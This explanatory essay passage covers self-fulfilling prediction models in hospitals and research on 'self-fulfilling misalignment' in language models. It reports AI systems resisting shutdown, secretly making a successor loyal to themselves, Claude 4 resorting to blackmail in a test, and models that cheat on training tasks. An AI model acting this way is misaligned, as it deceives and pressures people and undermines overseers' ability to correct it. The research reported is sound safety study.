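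In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) use proofs and simulations, not patient records, to work out when this mistake can happen. Their main example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to people with advanced cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital wants to reserve it for those likely to live longest, and it uses a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing.

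Suppose a hospital that treats every patient has 100 with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Six months later, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive. A model fitted to these records predicts a 60 per cent chance of surviving six months for patients with slow-growing tumours and a 40 per cent chance for the others. The hospital then decides to treat only patients whose predicted chance is above 50 per cent.

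But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose only 20 of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive without it, while those with slow-growing tumours do equally well either way. The hospital is now giving radiotherapy only to patients who don't benefit from it, and 80 of the next 200 patients survive instead of 100.

A common measure of such a model is the AUC, or "area under the curve". If one patient who survived is paired with one who died, the AUC is the share of such pairs in which the survivor had the better forecast, with ties counting as half. In this example, the AUC rose from 0.60 before the new policy to 0.71 after it, because the deaths the policy caused were all among patients with poor forecasts. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

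The opposite can happen when doctors give extra treatment to patients at high risk. Suppose a model gives 100 people a 30 per cent chance of a heart attack and another 100 a 10 per cent chance. Doctors treat the first group, which halves their risk. There are then 25 heart attacks instead of 40, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. Someone might withdraw the model for poor performance even though its predictions were helping doctors prevent heart attacks.

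Another check is calibration. In the cancer example, about 40 per cent of patients with a 40 per cent forecast of survival should survive. The harmful policy fails because only 20 per cent of them do. The beneficial policy also fails, because 15 per cent of the high-risk group have heart attacks instead of the forecast 30 per cent. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it only if its use made no difference to outcomes. This means that either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for people on whom the treatment had no effect.

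So poor calibration shows that something has changed, but not whether the change was good. Retraining can also hide the change. If the cancer hospital refitted the model to its latest records, the predicted survival rate for patients with fast-growing tumours would fall to 20 per cent, matching the actual rate. The hospital would continue to withhold treatment, and survival would stay at 20 per cent. The model would be performatively stable, and the new data would not show that these patients could have done better with treatment.

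Which of MacKenzie's classes this case belongs to depends on how one measures the model's fit. Using the model made the world more like its predictions as measured by the AUC, which would be Barnesian performativity. But its forecast for one group went from exactly right to 20 points wrong, which would be counterperformativity if fit is measured by calibration.

The proofs cover a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. In the simulations, harmful policies with a higher AUC appeared under fairly ordinary treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The problem could therefore easily occur, but the simulations don't measure how often it does. To find out whether a particular model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen doctors or clinics and compares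 their patients' outcomes with those of the other patients.

### Teaching a language model what AI is like

A language model learns from huge amounts of text, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about how AI systems might deceive the people who build them. If a developer then tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it might behave like the AI systems described in that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this "self-fulfilling misalignment". A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by resisting attempts to shut it down.

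To test the idea, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the training text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent machines and creatures, which removed about 9 per cent of the documents. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of specially written documents, which described AI systems misbehaving in one case and behaving well when a lot was at stake in the other. Other language models wrote these documents in styles such as news articles, research papers and stories.

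Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the system's own. The misalignment score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model picked the bad action. The special documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 tested whether any effect carried over to situations the documents had not covered.

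| What the model read | Score on covered scenarios | Score on other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, and that effect carried over to the other scenarios. This is fairly strong evidence of Barnesian performativity, because describing AI systems as well behaved made an AI system behave better, at least on this test. The definition applies here in the same way, although the description is not an economic one.

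The evidence for the more worrying effect is weaker. Documents about misaligned AI raised the score by only six points, and only on scenarios they had covered. A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so a score of 51 could mean the model had no settled tendency, not that it preferred to misbehave. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary web text does some harm. But the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as frightening stories, so the comparison cannot show which kind of text was responsible.

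Before releasing a model, developers normally train it further on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. Tice and colleagues did this with all four models. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model originally trained only on ordinary text scored 34 per cent, and the one trained with extra documents about aligned AI scored 9 per cent. The gap between them shrank from 36 points to 25.

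The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI now scored lower for misalignment than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. If so, descriptions of misaligned AI helped produce a better-behaved model, which would be counterperformativity. But when they added such documents only near the end of the first stage of training, some of the resulting models stayed more misaligned.

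The study has other limits, most of which Tice and colleagues acknowledge. They trained each model only once, because a single run took about 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. In the test, the models only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task. The later training dealt mainly with toxic language and dangerous requests, not with the deception and power-seeking in the test, so training aimed at deception and power-seeking might have closed more of the gap.

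### Replications and doubts

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, thinks that the text a model is first trained on is "a minority influence" on its alignment and that later training matters much more. The 25-point gap suggests that this text can be more than a minor influence in a small model with light later training, but it doesn't settle the question for the largest models, whose later training is far more extensive.

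OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that Tice and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasts in leading models, after models learn to reason, or when they carry out realistic tasks. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI trained a model similar to its o4-mini on documents of the same kind, between the model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that improves its abilities.

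Anthropic blamed similar text after its model Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in a test. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company's researchers as believing that the source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes experiments in training Claude on other documents, including fiction and discussions of Claude's character. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it directly would require training the same model without that text and repeating the test.

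*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment that provides better evidence that the meaning of the text matters. Models that learn to cheat on their training tasks sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated ways, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment. In this experiment, documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad eliminated the wider misbehaviour. But Tice and colleagues found that their documents about aligned AI did not prevent emergent misalignment. Perhaps general good examples are not enough, and a text has to address the particular behaviour in question.

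Filtering may also have drawbacks. One reader of the study guessed, on the forum LessWrong, that removing discussion of AI would make models better behaved overall but could cause new kinds of misalignment. Tice and colleagues similarly argue that a model that has never read about dangerous situations may not know what is at stake in one. Their results favour adding good examples over removing bad ones.

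### How training text differs from a device

The options formula affected prices because people used it to calculate. A story about a rogue computer can help to form the kind of system it describes just by being in a language model's training text, and the developer who included it may not know it is there.

This is closer to what Healy calls indoctrination. It differs from a self-fulfilling prophecy because the writer need not believe the description. A novelist who invents a treacherous computer, for example, isn't predicting anything. The developer need not believe the description either, and in this respect training text does resemble one of Callon's devices.

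Traders could use a price sheet the day it arrived, but a new book about AI has no effect by this route until a developer trains a model on it. Developers can also choose the next model's training data, whereas no one in Chicago could decide which theories the other traders would learn.

The limits on false descriptions are also looser, because arbitrage does not correct them. If thousands of documents described AI assistants as always choosing the longer of two answers, a model might well learn to do so. Developers can test for such habits and train them away, but only if they think to look. Descriptions can't give a model every property, though, and a model won't learn to break codes by reading about computers that can break any code.

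### When many people share a model

Language models also influence the people who use them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions and AI assistance made different people's work more alike. Developers may then train later models on the outputs that users liked best. In the paper's mathematical model of this loop, users' tastes drift towards what the generative model produces. If the generative model learns only from outputs that users have picked, one kind of output can take over once it has a large enough lead. Mixing in enough outside data prevents this.

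Financial markets could be especially sensitive to such similarity, because they work partly by averaging people's separate judgements. Suppose 100 traders estimate what a share is worth, each with a typical error of $10. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the average has a typical error of $1. If the traders all consult the same language model and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the average is about $7. To bring it back to $1, the shared model would have to reduce each trader's error to about $1.40.

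Traders who think alike don't necessarily make prices unstable. Overlapping positions did so much damage in 1998 because losses and borrowing forced many holders to sell at once. Studies of writing can't show whether traders who share a language model would end up in the same situation. For that to happen, sharing the model would have to make their trades more alike, and prices would have to move more as a result.

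It would be hard to establish even the first of these, because traders who use different models still read the same news. A researcher could look at the days around a provider's update to its model. If the model's users changed their trades in the same direction and users of other models didn't, news would be an unlikely explanation. The researcher could then check whether prices moved towards the new model's valuations, which would be Barnesian performativity, and whether prices fell further when its users had to sell.
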